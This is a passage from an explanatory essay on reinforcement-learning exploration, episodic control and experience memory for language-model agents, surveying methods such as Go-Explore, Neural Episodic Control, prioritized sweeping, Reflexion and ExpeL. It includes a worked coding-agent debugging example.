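Memory can shorten the search for a first success if the agent also remembers places it reached without a reward. Suppose the agent in the ten-step problem saves each new step it reaches and starts its next attempt from the furthest one. It no longer has to make ten right choices in a row. With a coin toss at each step, it makes one wrong choice on average for every right one, so it fails ten times on average before it succeeds. It therefore needs an average of 11 attempts, compared with 1,024 when every attempt starts from the beginning.

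Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, built an algorithm called Go-Explore on this idea. They blame poor exploration on two faults in earlier methods: agents forget how to get back to promising places, and the random actions they take to explore knock them off course on the way there. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached and repeats the following steps:

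1. Choose a situation from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it, for instance by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there, for instance with random actions.
4. Add any new situations to the archive. If a situation is already there, keep the better route to it, such as one that is shorter or scores higher.

The program shrinks each game screen to a coarse image and treats screens that then look alike as the same situation, which keeps the archive manageable. After the program finds good routes, a second phase trains a neural network on them, because a fixed list of actions fails as soon as something unexpected happens. This phase adapts the approach in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), where an agent starts near the end of a recorded success and moves its starting point back as it learns. On the cliffwalk, with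 that approach, the amount of training needed grows roughly quadratically with the number of steps instead of exponentially.

Montezuma's Revenge had been a famous challenge for years when Go-Explore's trained network averaged 43,791 points on it, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method and 4,753 for an average human. The score depended heavily on which situations the archive treated as the same. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined situations by the player's position, room, level and keys instead of a coarse image, the network averaged 1,731,645, more than the human world record of 1.2 million.

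A simulated robot task gives clearer evidence that the archive itself helps. The robot arm earned a reward only if it put an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, never got a reward in a billion frames. Another agent earned bonuses for reaching new situations, used the same definition of a situation as Go-Explore, and had 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore, but it never got a reward either. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the networks trained on them succeeded in 99% of trials.

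The main limitation is that the agent must be able to return to an earlier state. A simulator can restore any saved state, and a coding agent can often restore a saved copy of its files, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent returns to an earlier state by taking actions instead of restoring a saved one.

An alternative is to reward the agent for novelty. In the method of Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, the agent trains on the game's reward plus a weighted bonus:

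reward used in training = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The agent stores an embedding of every situation it meets in the current episode. Its bonus at each step is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of similar situations already stored. With four similar situations, the bonus is half what it would be with one. The embedding is trained to predict which action the agent took between two screens, so that the agent doesn't collect bonuses for watching things change by themselves, such as passing traffic. A separate, slower measure of novelty can multiply the bonus by up to five in situations that have been rare throughout training.

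This episodic store empties at the start of every episode, so it isn't an experience memory in the sense used here. It guides exploration, and the lasting learning goes into the agent's weights. How much it helped depended on the game. In Pitfall!, where the best earlier method in the comparison had scored 0, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 and learned to cross 14 rooms before reaching its first reward. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 10,400, the same as a similar agent with a slow novelty bonus but no episodic store.

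Agent57, which Badia and colleagues developed from Never Give Up, also adjusts how much it explores and how far ahead it looks. In 2020 it became the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took longer on hard exploration games such as Montezuma's Revenge. The last was Skiing, after 78 billion frames. Rewards in Skiing are easy to find, but it is hard to tell which actions led to them.

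Later tests of Never Give Up's episodic bonus were less favourable. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), agents without a novelty bonus had an average return of 0. Combining Never Give Up's bonus with another novelty bonus helped, but a newer episodic bonus worked considerably better. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that a new implementation of Never Give Up found no reward in 50 million steps of Montezuma's Revenge. The original ran for 35 billion frames, so this result mostly shows how much experience the method needs.

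### One result after thousands of tokens

Developers also train language models with sparse rewards. The model writes a long solution or works through a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that passed. In *RAPID* (2025), as in much of this work, the reward arrives only when the output is complete. *RAPID* cites earlier findings that rewards for intermediate steps may not help, because it is hard to predict whether an unfinished answer is on the right track. This is like the ten-step problem, but with thousands of steps and a trained model that starts out far better than chance.

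One way to measure how little such a reward teaches is to count bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a model that passes with probability p, *bits per sample*, an essay on training efficiency, gives the maximum average information from one pass-or-fail result as:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An attempt provides an average of 1 bit of information when p, the probability of success, is one half. In the ten-step problem, where p = 1/1,024, the average is about 0.011 bits. A success there provides 10 bits, exactly enough to specify ten choices between two actions, but a failure provides only about 0.0014 bits, and nearly every attempt fails. According to the essay, training is also erratic at low pass rates, because most batches of attempts contain no success and the occasional success causes a sudden large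 update.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies this counting to real training runs. At one bit per attempt, the lab's run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, provided at most about 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, which provided at most 5.3 million bits. If attempts are thousands of tokens long, that is about 1,000 times less information per token than in supervised learning, where the model sees the correct next token every time. The lab also found that training a small add-on of 3 million weights worked as well as training the whole 8-billion-weight model. This is consistent with there being little information to absorb, but it doesn't measure how much the model absorbed.

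Longer tasks provide less information per token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that training on long chains of reasoning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens, and training on long agent tasks less than 1 bit per million. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, provides about 3 bits per token through most of training. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some bits are worth much more than others, according to the article.

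When success is too rare, a model can barely improve. In a small experiment in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a language model was trained to sort words into categories. When only an exact match earned a reward, the average reward stayed close to zero for 100,000 episodes. When the model got partial credit for similar answers, its average reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. This rise shows that the model could learn from partial credit, but not how many answers became exactly right, because the two rewards use different scales.

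Reinforcement learning is faster in practice than counting bits suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that it often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of updates, sometimes with large gains after ten. The paper offers a explanation it calls speculative, that the few bits from a pass-or-fail result all concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. In support, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful outputs works less well, even though it gives a signal on every token. *sft v rl* (2025) collects related objections from other researchers. One is that a bit confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than a bit confirming a common one. Another is that the one-bit limit applies only when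 the output is judged as a whole, without rewards along the way.

These arguments explain why a model that already succeeds sometimes can learn fast, but not how a model finds its first success. *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a forum discussion, describes a task that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time would succeed about once in a million attempts. This is why *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* stresses the training before reinforcement learning. That training has to raise the pass rate enough for rewards to appear.

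Researchers agree less about how the compute needed for further gains grows with scale. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute at answer time takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data behind this estimate are thin. Low information per token doesn't settle the question either, because if it reduced learning efficiency by a constant factor, every gain would take more compute but later gains wouldn't become relatively harder.

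A language agent with a memory can learn from more than the final result. *bits per sample* gives the example of an entrepreneur, who learns very little from whether her last company succeeded and much more from what she saw while running it. Monday's transcript contains such details, including the "connection refused" message and what happened when Redis started. The transcript, or a reflection the agent wrote on it, would be useful on Tuesday even if the agent had never fixed the original bug. But the transcript doesn't mark which of the forty steps mattered, so the model that reads it has to do the credit assignment.

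## Episodic control: choosing actions by remembered results

Episodic control means choosing actions by looking up the returns that followed similar past situations. An agent that repeats whatever led to its best result so far can avoid some of the work of credit assignment. The idea comes from neuroscience, where Lengyel and Dayan asked in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007) why an animal should ever act on its memory of a single event when it could use statistics from many events.

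Their answer depends on the weaknesses of two other ways of making decisions. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and searches through the possible consequences. It makes good use of limited data, but the search soon becomes too large to finish, and cutting it short introduces errors. A habitual agent, such as one that uses Q-learning, stores an estimate of each action's value and needs no search. However, it calculates those estimates from other estimates, which are poor at first.

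Lengyel and Dayan proposed a simpler rule for the early stage of learning. When the agent gets a larger reward than it expected, it saves the sequence of situations and actions that led there. If it later meets a situation from a saved sequence, it follows that sequence. If several apply, it follows the one with the largest reward. The agent doesn't need to search or gradually spread credit.

They expected the rule to do best early because search errors do the most harm then. After little experience, the estimated values of different actions are close together, so a small error can reverse their order. More experience widens the gaps, so the same error is less likely to do this.

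Lengyel and Dayan tested this in simulated decision trees, where each action led at random to one of several next states and rewards came only at the end. After a few samples of each action, episodic control beat a planner that made search errors. This lead lasted longer with four possible next states than with two. Episodic control barely improved with further experience, and a planner without errors did better. Lengyel and Dayan chose the size of the planner's errors, so the simulations show that an early advantage is possible but not how large it would be in practice.

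### A table of the best results so far

Nine years later, Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, turned the proposal into a program that plays video games. The program keeps a table Q(s, a) with the highest return it has ever obtained after taking action a in situation s. It works like this:

1. Convert the screen into an embedding s. In one version, the program multiplies the pixels by a fixed random matrix to get 64 numbers, which roughly preserves the distances between screens.
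2. Estimate the return for each action. If the table contains this exact situation with this action, use the stored value. Otherwise, average the values of the k most similar situations in which the agent took that action:

   Q̂(s, a) = (1/k) × [Q(s₁, a) + Q(s₂, a) + … + Q(s_k, a)]

3. Take the action with the highest estimate, except for a random action about once in 200 steps.
4. At the end of the episode, work backward through it, calculate the return G_t from each step and update the table:

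   Q(s_t, a_t) ← max(Q(s_t, a_t), G_t)

If the table has no entry for that situation and action, the program stores G_t. A stored value can only increase. For Atari games, the table holds up to a million entries per action, and when it is full the program drops the least recently updated entry. One good episode can change what the agent does in the next, so in the ten-step problem the agent would repeat the right path after its first success.

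Blundell and colleagues compared this agent with DQN, DQN with prioritised replay, and A3C on five Atari games. It initially learned faster than the others in every game, but some of them eventually overtook it on Q*bert and River Raid. Blundell and colleagues explain that episodes grow longer as the agent improves, so each one adds relatively little new experience, whereas a neural network can generalise from what it has already seen.

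The Atari games in these experiments suited a lookup table unusually well because they involved no chance and each episode began from one of thirty positions. Depending on the game, the agent found an exact match in its table for about 10% to 60% of the situations and actions it looked up. Blundell and colleagues therefore also tested it in Labyrinth, a three-dimensional environment where the starting position and direction varied. Fewer than 0.1% of lookups there found an exact match, so the agent had to rely on similar situations. It averaged the results from 50 of them, compared with 11 in Atari.

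On the easiest level, where the agent collected apples, the episodic agent quickly learned to walk towards them, but A3C later found a more efficient way to collect them. A second level added lemons, worth minus one point each. The episodic agent reached a good score in under 3 million frames, or 14 hours of play, while A3C needed more than 40 million frames, or 185 hours, to match it.

The hardest level, a maze with two junctions in a row, had the rarest rewards. One of its four ends held an apple worth 1 point, and the other three held lemons worth −1. A coloured sign at each junction showed which way to turn. The episodic agent took 20 to 30 million frames to reach a positive average score. A3C never did, because the few rewards it found changed its network too little. This is good evidence that lookup helps an agent exploit rare successes, although the agent still needed at least 90 hours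 of play.

### Learned embeddings and values that can fall

A random matrix treats all pixels alike, so two screens can look similar to it even if one contains an enemy a few pixels wide. Pritzel and colleagues dealt with this by training a neural network to produce the embedding, with the game's rewards as its guide. Their agent, Neural Episodic Control, converts the screen into an embedding h and compares it with the stored embeddings h_i for each action. Each stored embedding has a value v_i, and the estimate is a weighted average of those values:

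Q(s, a) = Σ w_i v_i, where w_i = k(h, h_i) / Σ_j k(h, h_j)

and k(h, h_i) = 1 / (‖h − h_i‖² + δ)

The term ‖h − h_i‖² is the squared distance between the two embeddings, and δ is a small constant (0.001) that prevents division by zero. Suppose the agent finds three neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 4, with values of 8, 2 and 2. Ignoring δ, the weights are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Neural Episodic Control therefore estimates 6, higher than the plain average of 4, because the nearest neighbour counts most. The real agent uses up to 50 neighbours.

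Lengyel and Dayan had anticipated this kind of lookup. They noted that recalling many similar episodes and weighting them by distance would amount to a statistical summary. They thought it implausible that a brain does this, because brains, unlike computers, have difficulty recalling many similar events separately.

Neural Episodic Control also changes what the agent writes. Instead of the full return, it uses the rewards from the next N steps plus a remembered estimate of what comes after them:

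Q⁽ᴺ⁾(s_t, a_t) = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_{t+N−1} + γᴺ max Q(s_{t+N}, a′)

γ is the discount factor, which was 0.99, and N was 100. If the exact embedding is already in memory, the agent moves the stored value Q_i part of the way towards the new one:

Q_i ← Q_i + α(Q⁽ᴺ⁾ − Q_i)

With α = 1, the new value replaces the old one, and with α = 0.1, the old value moves a tenth of the way toward the new one. Unlike the maximum rule, this update can lower a stored value. Pritzel and colleagues found that a high α worked, so stored values could change quickly while the network producing the embeddings changed slowly.

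On the 57 Atari games, Neural Episodic Control's median score was about 4 percentage points higher than that of Model-Free Episodic Control after 1 million frames, and about 9 points higher after 10 million. The network methods caught up sooner on the mean than on the median. Neural Episodic Control had the highest mean at 10 million frames, 99.8% of the human level, but three of the network methods had passed it by 20 million. By 40 million, its mean was 144.8%, compared with 440.9% for Q*(λ). A few very high scores can dominate the mean, so the median better reflects performance on a typical game.

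Part of the episodic agents' early lead comes from using the true rewards, rather than from memory. Developers must limit every reward for DQN and A3C to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, so these agents can't distinguish a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, Neural Episodic Control tried to make the enemies vulnerable and attack them for large rewards, while the network methods mostly collected small ones. But Neural Episodic Control also learned much faster on Pong and Boxing, where all rewards were already within the limits.

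Scores on games with rare rewards are mixed. The table shows results after 10 million frames. The last column gives the best score among DQN, prioritised replay, Q*(λ), Retrace(λ) and A3C.

| Game | Model-Free Episodic Control | Neural Episodic Control | Best of five network methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 76.4 | 42.1 | 2.6 |
| Pitfall! | −79.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Venture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.6 |
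| Freeway | 0.6 | 13.5 | 22.2 |
| Private Eye | 3,963.8 | 162.2 | 1,230.4 |
| Gravitar | 1,011.3 | 1,257.0 | 218.9 |
| Solaris | 8,717.5 | 7,201.0 | 3,211.8 |

Both episodic agents did well on Gravitar and Solaris. Only the agent with the maximum rule did well on Private Eye, possibly because it kept the result of a rare good run that the other agent's updates diluted. Neither made real progress on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! or Venture, since an agent can't look up a reward it has never found.

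More recent experiments also suggest that exploration and memory solve different problems. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports tests of novelty bonuses on agents with and without memory in their neural networks. On MysteryPath, a sparse-reward task, agents with memory never sustained success without a bonus but did so reliably with one. The score of an agent without memory fell from 0.062 to 0.002 with one of the bonuses. On another task, a bonus cut the experience one agent needed from 12.6 million steps to 0.7 million, but on a third it made no difference.

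### Robots, and a memory for failures

A table with a separate entry for each action works for a joystick but not for a robot arm, which can apply any force within a range. Continuous Episodic Control, a method by Yang and colleagues, instead stores records that each contain a situation, the action taken there and the return that followed. The agent adds a record if a new situation is far from every stored one. If the situation is close to a stored one, the agent replaces that record only when the new return is higher.

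To choose an action, the agent finds up to k nearby records and copies the action from one of them, with a probability that depends on its return v_i:

p(i) = e^(v_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(v_j/τ)

A lower τ makes the agent favour the best record more strongly. With τ = 0.1, it is about seven times as likely to copy an action with a return of 1 as one with a return of 0.8. During training, the agent sometimes adds random noise so that it also tries actions outside its memory.

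Yang and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the goal. On all four, it learned faster than SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and EMAC, which uses an episodic memory to help train a network. Its lead was smaller on a task where a robot arm had to reach a point in open space. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks, because finding the goal again by trial and error takes a long time in a maze with narrow passages, and remembering the route saves much of that time. However, they used different settings for each navigation task, including values of τ from 0.1 to 10, so the method might need some tuning to show the same benefit on a new task.

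A cruder method is to repeat the whole of the best episode so far, as Lengyel and Dayan first suggested. In *Repetition as Reinforcement*, Yamani, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this with SAC and TD3, another algorithm for continuous control. Whenever an episode sets a new record for total reward, the agent repeats its actions for a fixed number of episodes, regardless of what happens. The starting position varies a little each time, so the repetitions give the network new but similar experience to learn from. This worked better on most of eight simulated tasks than both the plain algorithms and versions trained to imitate their own best episodes.

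All these methods store successes, but an agent that wants to stop repeating mistakes also needs to remember failures. In early training, a walking robot produces little else, because most attempts soon end in a fall. Miao (2026), in *Learning From Failures*, stores the last steps before each fall or collision. A network learns to predict from a situation and an action how badly things will go, and its embeddings serve for retrieval. At each step, the robot's ordinary policy proposes several actions, usually five or ten. The program retrieves the worst failures from similar situations and scores each proposal:

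S_i = D_i − λρ_i

D_i measures how far the proposed action in the current situation is from what the robot did before those failures. ρ_i is the predicted risk, and λ sets how much the risk counts. The robot takes the action with the highest score.

Miao added this memory to three reinforcement-learning algorithms on four simulated walking tasks. It improved sample efficiency by an average of 33.11% across the twelve combinations, with gains ranging from 1.98% to 61.86%. The clearest sign that it prevented falls comes from a simulated humanoid. Between 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, the humanoid's episodes lasted an average of 829 steps with the memory and 431 without it, out of a possible 1,000. EMAC, which relies on successes, had a lower peak score than SAC with the failure memory on all four tasks, and a lower peak than plain SAC on three of them.

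Miao also used the method to train a two-legged robot, which climbed a real staircase in about seven seconds. Miao made no comparison on the real stairs because the policy trained without the memory had already done poorly in a second simulator. A memory of failures can also make an agent too cautious. When Miao defined similar situations too broadly, the agent avoided useful actions too, and its best score dropped. With too narrow a definition, it found few relevant failures and learned slowly at first.

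### When one lucky result decides everything

The maximum rule fails when the same action can have different results by chance. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B. A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. B always gives 2. Under the maximum rule, the agent stores 2 for B, and 0 for A until A first gives a reward. It then stores 10 for A, and no later result can lower that value. From then on, the agent chooses A almost every time and gets about half the reward it would have gotten from B.

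Exploration makes this almost inevitable. An agent that acts at random once in 200 choices, and picks A half of those times, tries A about once in 400 choices. It gets its lucky result after about 4,000 choices on average, and then does worse than before. Blundell and colleagues warn that their rule would take excessive risks in such environments, and Yang and colleagues concede that theirs can't learn the best solution there.

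In principle, the problem is milder when situations never repeat exactly. If the agent has stored the results of 50 similar gambles separately, averaging them gives a value close to 1. But random noise can make it harder to find the right similar records.

A simple fix is to store the latest return instead of the highest. After a lucky result, the agent would then probably lose on its next try and go back to option B. Blundell and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, and it did worse than storing the highest return, presumably because a single bad episode could erase a good discovery.

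Neural Episodic Control updates a stored value by moving it a fraction α of the way toward the new result. Suppose the stored value of option A is 0 when A pays 10. With α = 0.5, the value rises to 5, and the agent chooses A until two losses in a row bring the value down to 1.25. With α = 0.1, the value rises only to 1, so the agent sensibly stays with B. But if A had changed and now paid 10 every time, the agent with α = 0.1 would need three payouts before it preferred A. With a small α, a lucky payout is less likely to mislead the agent, but the agent also loses the ability to learn from a single success, which was the reason for using episodic control.

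Le, George and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls*, tested a more elaborate fix. Their agent writes each new return to several neighbouring entries at once, moving each towards it by an amount that depends on similarity, so that the stored values settle near the true average. It then combines the memory's estimate with that of a slower network:

Q = f × Q_memory + Q_network

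Here f is a weight between 0 and 1 that another network sets for each situation. At first the agent relies mainly on the memory, and later more on the network.

They added three kinds of noise to simple control problems: random variation in the rewards, a 20% chance of reversing a reward's sign, and a 50% chance that the agent would see its previous situation instead of the new one. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Model-Free Episodic Control learned quickly but overestimated the value of its actions and never solved the problem. On harder problems, Model-Free Episodic Control and Neural Episodic Control failed to learn, while DQN learned slowly. The combined agent solved the noisy Cart Pole within 10,000 steps and did best on the harder problems. Its memory did badly when used without the network.

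The combined agent also reached a median of 117.2% of the human level on the 57 Atari games after 10 million frames, more than twice the score of Neural Episodic Control. So a memory can be more useful as a temporary guide for a slower learner than as the sole basis for decisions. But the agent has many settings, and Le and colleagues say they couldn't fully tune all of them.

No way of combining returns can solve the problem completely, because chance and the agent's own mistakes can produce the same record. Suppose a door leads to a keypad, and the right code earns a reward of 10. The agent has gone through the door ten times, entering nine wrong codes and then the right one. Its record for the door is nine zeros and a 10, and option A could produce the same record. But the agent can now enter the right code every time, so the door is worth 10 and the maximum rule gives the correct answer.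 If the agent used the average, 1, it would go back to option B. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to record what each action led to, as well as the final return.

### Is prioritized sweeping better?

Prioritized sweeping, an algorithm from the early 1990s, keeps such a record. The agent counts how often each action led from one state to another and uses those counts to estimate the value of an action:

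Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′)

R(s, a) is the average immediate reward for action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the share of times that action led to state s′. The sum averages over chance outcomes, while the maximum applies only to the agent's next choice. Without discounting, the formula gives 1 for option A and 10 for the door. When a state's estimate changes, the agent updates the states that lead to that state, then the states that lead to those, starting with the largest changes. These updates use the stored counts and require no further attempts.

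Brea (2017), in *Is prioritized sweeping the better episodic control?*, argues that prioritized sweeping learns as fast as episodic control and ends up with better results. In a deterministic tree, each state can be reached in only one way, so prioritized sweeping's updates run backward along the latest episode. Brea shows that, with suitable starting values, these updates produce the same numbers as the maximum rule. In simulated trees with four actions per state and five levels, the learning curves of the two methods were almost identical.

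When Brea added chance to the trees, episodic control did well at first but soon settled on poor choices, while prioritized sweeping kept improving. The two methods also performed differently in a maze without chance, where the agent started at a random position and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Prioritized sweeping quickly learned to reach it from any position. Episodic control started well, but even Q-learning with an incentive to explore soon overtook it.

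*Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation* (Corneil, Gerstner and Brea, 2018) shows why with a T-shaped maze. In one episode, the agent starts in the right arm, passes the junction and runs out of time without a reward. In the next, it starts in the left arm, passes the same junction and finds a reward at the bottom. Episodic control stores the reward for the left arm but leaves the right arm's value at zero. Prioritized sweeping has recorded that both routes pass through the junction, so it raises the right arm's value too, although no episode starting there has earned a reward.

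To test whether prioritized sweeping outperforms episodic control because it uses more memory and computation, Brea ran a version that deletes its record of transitions after every episode and makes no more updates than episodic control. This version was still nearly optimal in the maze, where the agent often revisits states within a single episode. In the random trees, it was only slightly better than episodic control and clearly worse than full prioritized sweeping, because it could no longer average over episodes.

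Prioritized sweeping also makes exploration easier. If an agent starts with very high estimates for every action, it tries each one until poor results lower that action's estimate. Starting high doesn't work with the maximum rule, which would keep those starting values forever.

The argument for prioritized sweeping depends on the agent recognising when it has returned to the same state. With camera images or exact coordinates, it may never see the same input twice. Corneil and colleagues note that prioritized sweeping reduces to Model-Free Episodic Control when inputs never repeat and the task involves no chance. In their three-dimensional mazes, an agent saw exactly the same frame as in an earlier episode only 0.05% to 0.3% of the time.

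One solution is to train a neural network that converts each image into a short binary code, so that similar views share a code and count as one state. In one experiment, an agent trained in a T-shaped maze with the right arm blocked. It then saw a single 20-step run from that arm into the familiar stem, and could immediately assign sensible values to the new arm without changing the network's weights. This solves much of the difficulty with images, though it depends on the network grouping states correctly. If the network gives two different places the same code, the agent will plan routes that don't exist.

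Episodic control therefore keeps an advantage when an agent can judge that two situations are similar but can't reliably tell whether they are the same. It also needs no model of what follows each action. Some problems depend on one past event. Lengyel and Dayan, like Blundell and colleagues, mention scrub jays, which hide food and are better off remembering the exact place than searching wherever food is likely to be.

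Language-model agents often work under such conditions, since error messages and customer requests are seldom identical. Some recent designs borrow directly from episodic control. *Memento* (2025), which compares its memory with Neural Episodic Control, stores each case as a situation, an action and a reward. One version retrieves cases by cosine similarity, and another learns to estimate how useful each case will be. *MemRL* (2026) assigns values to the choice of which memory to retrieve. After each task, the agent uses the reward to adjust the values of the memories it retrieved, with a learning rate α, and does not change the language model's weights.

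Lucky results can also mislead these agents. If the coding agent happens to have an irrelevant note in its context window when it fixes a bug, the note gets some of the credit. A small α limits the effect of one such success, but if the agent seldom retrieves the note, it may never have enough trials to learn that the note is useless.

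## What to store: transcripts, lessons or procedures

An episodic-control agent stores the return from an action, which shows how well the action turned out but not why. An agent built on a language model can also store the whole transcript of an attempt, an explanation of what went wrong, a general rule, a list of steps or a working program. The shorter forms are easier to read and reuse, but the agent has to decide what mattered in order to write them, and it can be wrong.

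### Two attempts at the same bug

Suppose the developer of the payments program had limited the agent to thirty steps per attempt. The first attempt goes like this:

1. The agent runs the tests, and they all fail with "connection refused".
2. It spends 25 steps rewriting the networking module. The tests still fail with the same message.
3. It undoes the rewrite and runs out of steps. The reward is 0.

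The second attempt starts in a fresh session and goes better by luck:

1. The agent runs the tests and gets the same message.
2. It looks up the address that refused the connection and finds that Redis should be running there but isn't.
3. It starts Redis, and now only the refund test fails.
4. It corrects a rounding error in the refund code. All the tests pass, and the reward is 1.

The agent could keep any of five things from these attempts.

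| Form | What the agent would keep | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Every command, output and edit from both attempts | Nothing, but the few steps that mattered are unmarked |
| Reflection, written after the failure | "Rewriting the networking module didn't change the error, so the cause is probably elsewhere. Next time, check whether the server is running." | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
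| Lesson | "If every test fails with the same connection error, check the services the tests need before editing code." | The fact that the missing service was Redis |
| Workflow | "Find the address in the error, find the service that uses it, start the service, run the tests again." | The reasons for the steps |
| Code | A script that starts Redis if necessary and runs the tests | Everything except the actions |

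The script could be two lines long:

```
redis-cli ping || redis-server --daemonize yes
pytest
```

The first line checks whether Redis replies and starts it if it doesn't, and the second runs the tests.

For the next bug in the same project, the script is the most useful of the five, because the agent only has to run it. In another project that uses a different database, the script is useless, but the lesson and the workflow still apply. The transcript would help there only if the agent recognised that the two problems were similar. If a firewall were blocking the connection, an agent following the workflow would try to start a service that was already running, while the lesson would at least keep it from rewriting code.

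The forms also go out of date differently. If the project stops using Redis, the script may fail with an error message that shows the agent something has changed, but an outdated sentence gives no such sign.

### Explaining a failure in words

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), agents write about their own failures. The agent attempts a task, and a test or another check marks the attempt as a pass or a fail. After a fail, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent then retries the task with its last few reflections in the context window. With GPT-4, this raised the share of HumanEval programming exercises solved from 80% to 91%.

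A written reflection is a form of credit assignment. In the failed attempt above, every step has the same return, 0, which shows only that the attempt failed. The language model can use other evidence to work out why. The error message was the same before and after the rewrite, so the rewrite probably had nothing to do with the cause. The model also learned in training that "connection refused" often means no program is listening at that address.

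But the same trajectory fits other explanations. The agent could decide that its rewrite hadn't gone far enough, and note that it should change the retry settings too. That note would be consistent with the transcript, but it would lead the agent back to the networking module on its next attempt. The agent can also misinterpret a success. If it had cleared a cache just before starting Redis, it might attribute the success to clearing the cache, and it would have to stop Redis and rerun the tests to find out.

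Shinn and colleagues' results suggest that reflection needs good evidence. They translated the 50 hardest HumanEval problems into the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% of them with neither tests nor reflection, 52% with reflection alone, 60% with tests alone, and 68% with both. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the pattern agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that models repeat fewer wrong answers when they can see which tests failed.

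Reflexion also has a safeguard that most memory systems lack. The agent immediately retries the same task, so a wrong explanation usually leads to another failure, and the agent can then write a new one. When an agent saves a reflection for a future task, the explanation may go untested for weeks.

### Lessons and workflows for other tasks

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ExpeL*, looked for lessons that would carry over to tasks the agent hadn't tried. Their method works as follows:

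1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks, retrying failures as in Reflexion, and saves both its successes and its failures.
2. A language model compares failed and successful attempts at the same task. It also looks for common patterns in successes at different tasks.
3. The model edits a list of lessons by adding, rewriting, and voting for or against them. A lesson that loses all its votes drops off the list.
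4. In a new task, the agent reads the whole list, along with successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks.

Comparing two attempts at the same task makes credit assignment easier. Both attempts at the payments bug began with the same error message, but one then led to the networking module and the other to the address in the error. The reason for their different results probably lies after that split. In ExpeL's experiments, lessons alone helped more than retrieved trajectories alone on HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by combining facts from several articles. Trajectories alone helped more on ALFWorld's household tasks.

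*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores procedures for using websites. A language model picks out attempts that seem to have succeeded, extracts the steps they have in common and replaces specific details, such as product names, with placeholders. Workflows can build on earlier ones, so an agent that has learned to find a place by name can reuse those steps in a longer workflow for looking up the place's postal code. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the method raised the success rate by 51.1% relative to the baseline.

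More recent systems have tried to learn useful lessons with less supervision and over longer periods. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, without outside feedback. It then writes a few short items, each with a title, a description and the lesson itself, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. The method can therefore be used where there are no tests, though the judge can mistake a failure for a success.

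*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how to maintain a long list. A language model that rewrites the entire list after every task may cut too much. In one run, a single rewrite shrank the list from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no list.

ACE divides the work to avoid full rewrites. One model attempts the task, another draws lessons from the trajectory, and a third proposes small changes to individual entries, which an ordinary program merges into the list. Each entry records how often it has helped or done harm. ACE beat strong competing methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. It did less well on financial tasks without correct answers or other reliable feedback, and could then make the model perform worse than it would without ACE.

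### Experience as code

A program can check whether a script works by running it, but it can't check a paragraph of advice this way. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses this kind of check to keep a growing memory consistent. The system, OCM, stores what it has learned about an environment in two connected sets of Python code. Object knowledge describes the things in the environment and how they behave, for example that the agent has to open a closed container before it can reach the contents. Procedure knowledge is a set of separate files that each cover one pattern of interaction, such as a way to recover from a certain kind of failure. Every procedure file has to use the definitions in the object knowledge.

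After each task, OCM updates its memory in three steps:

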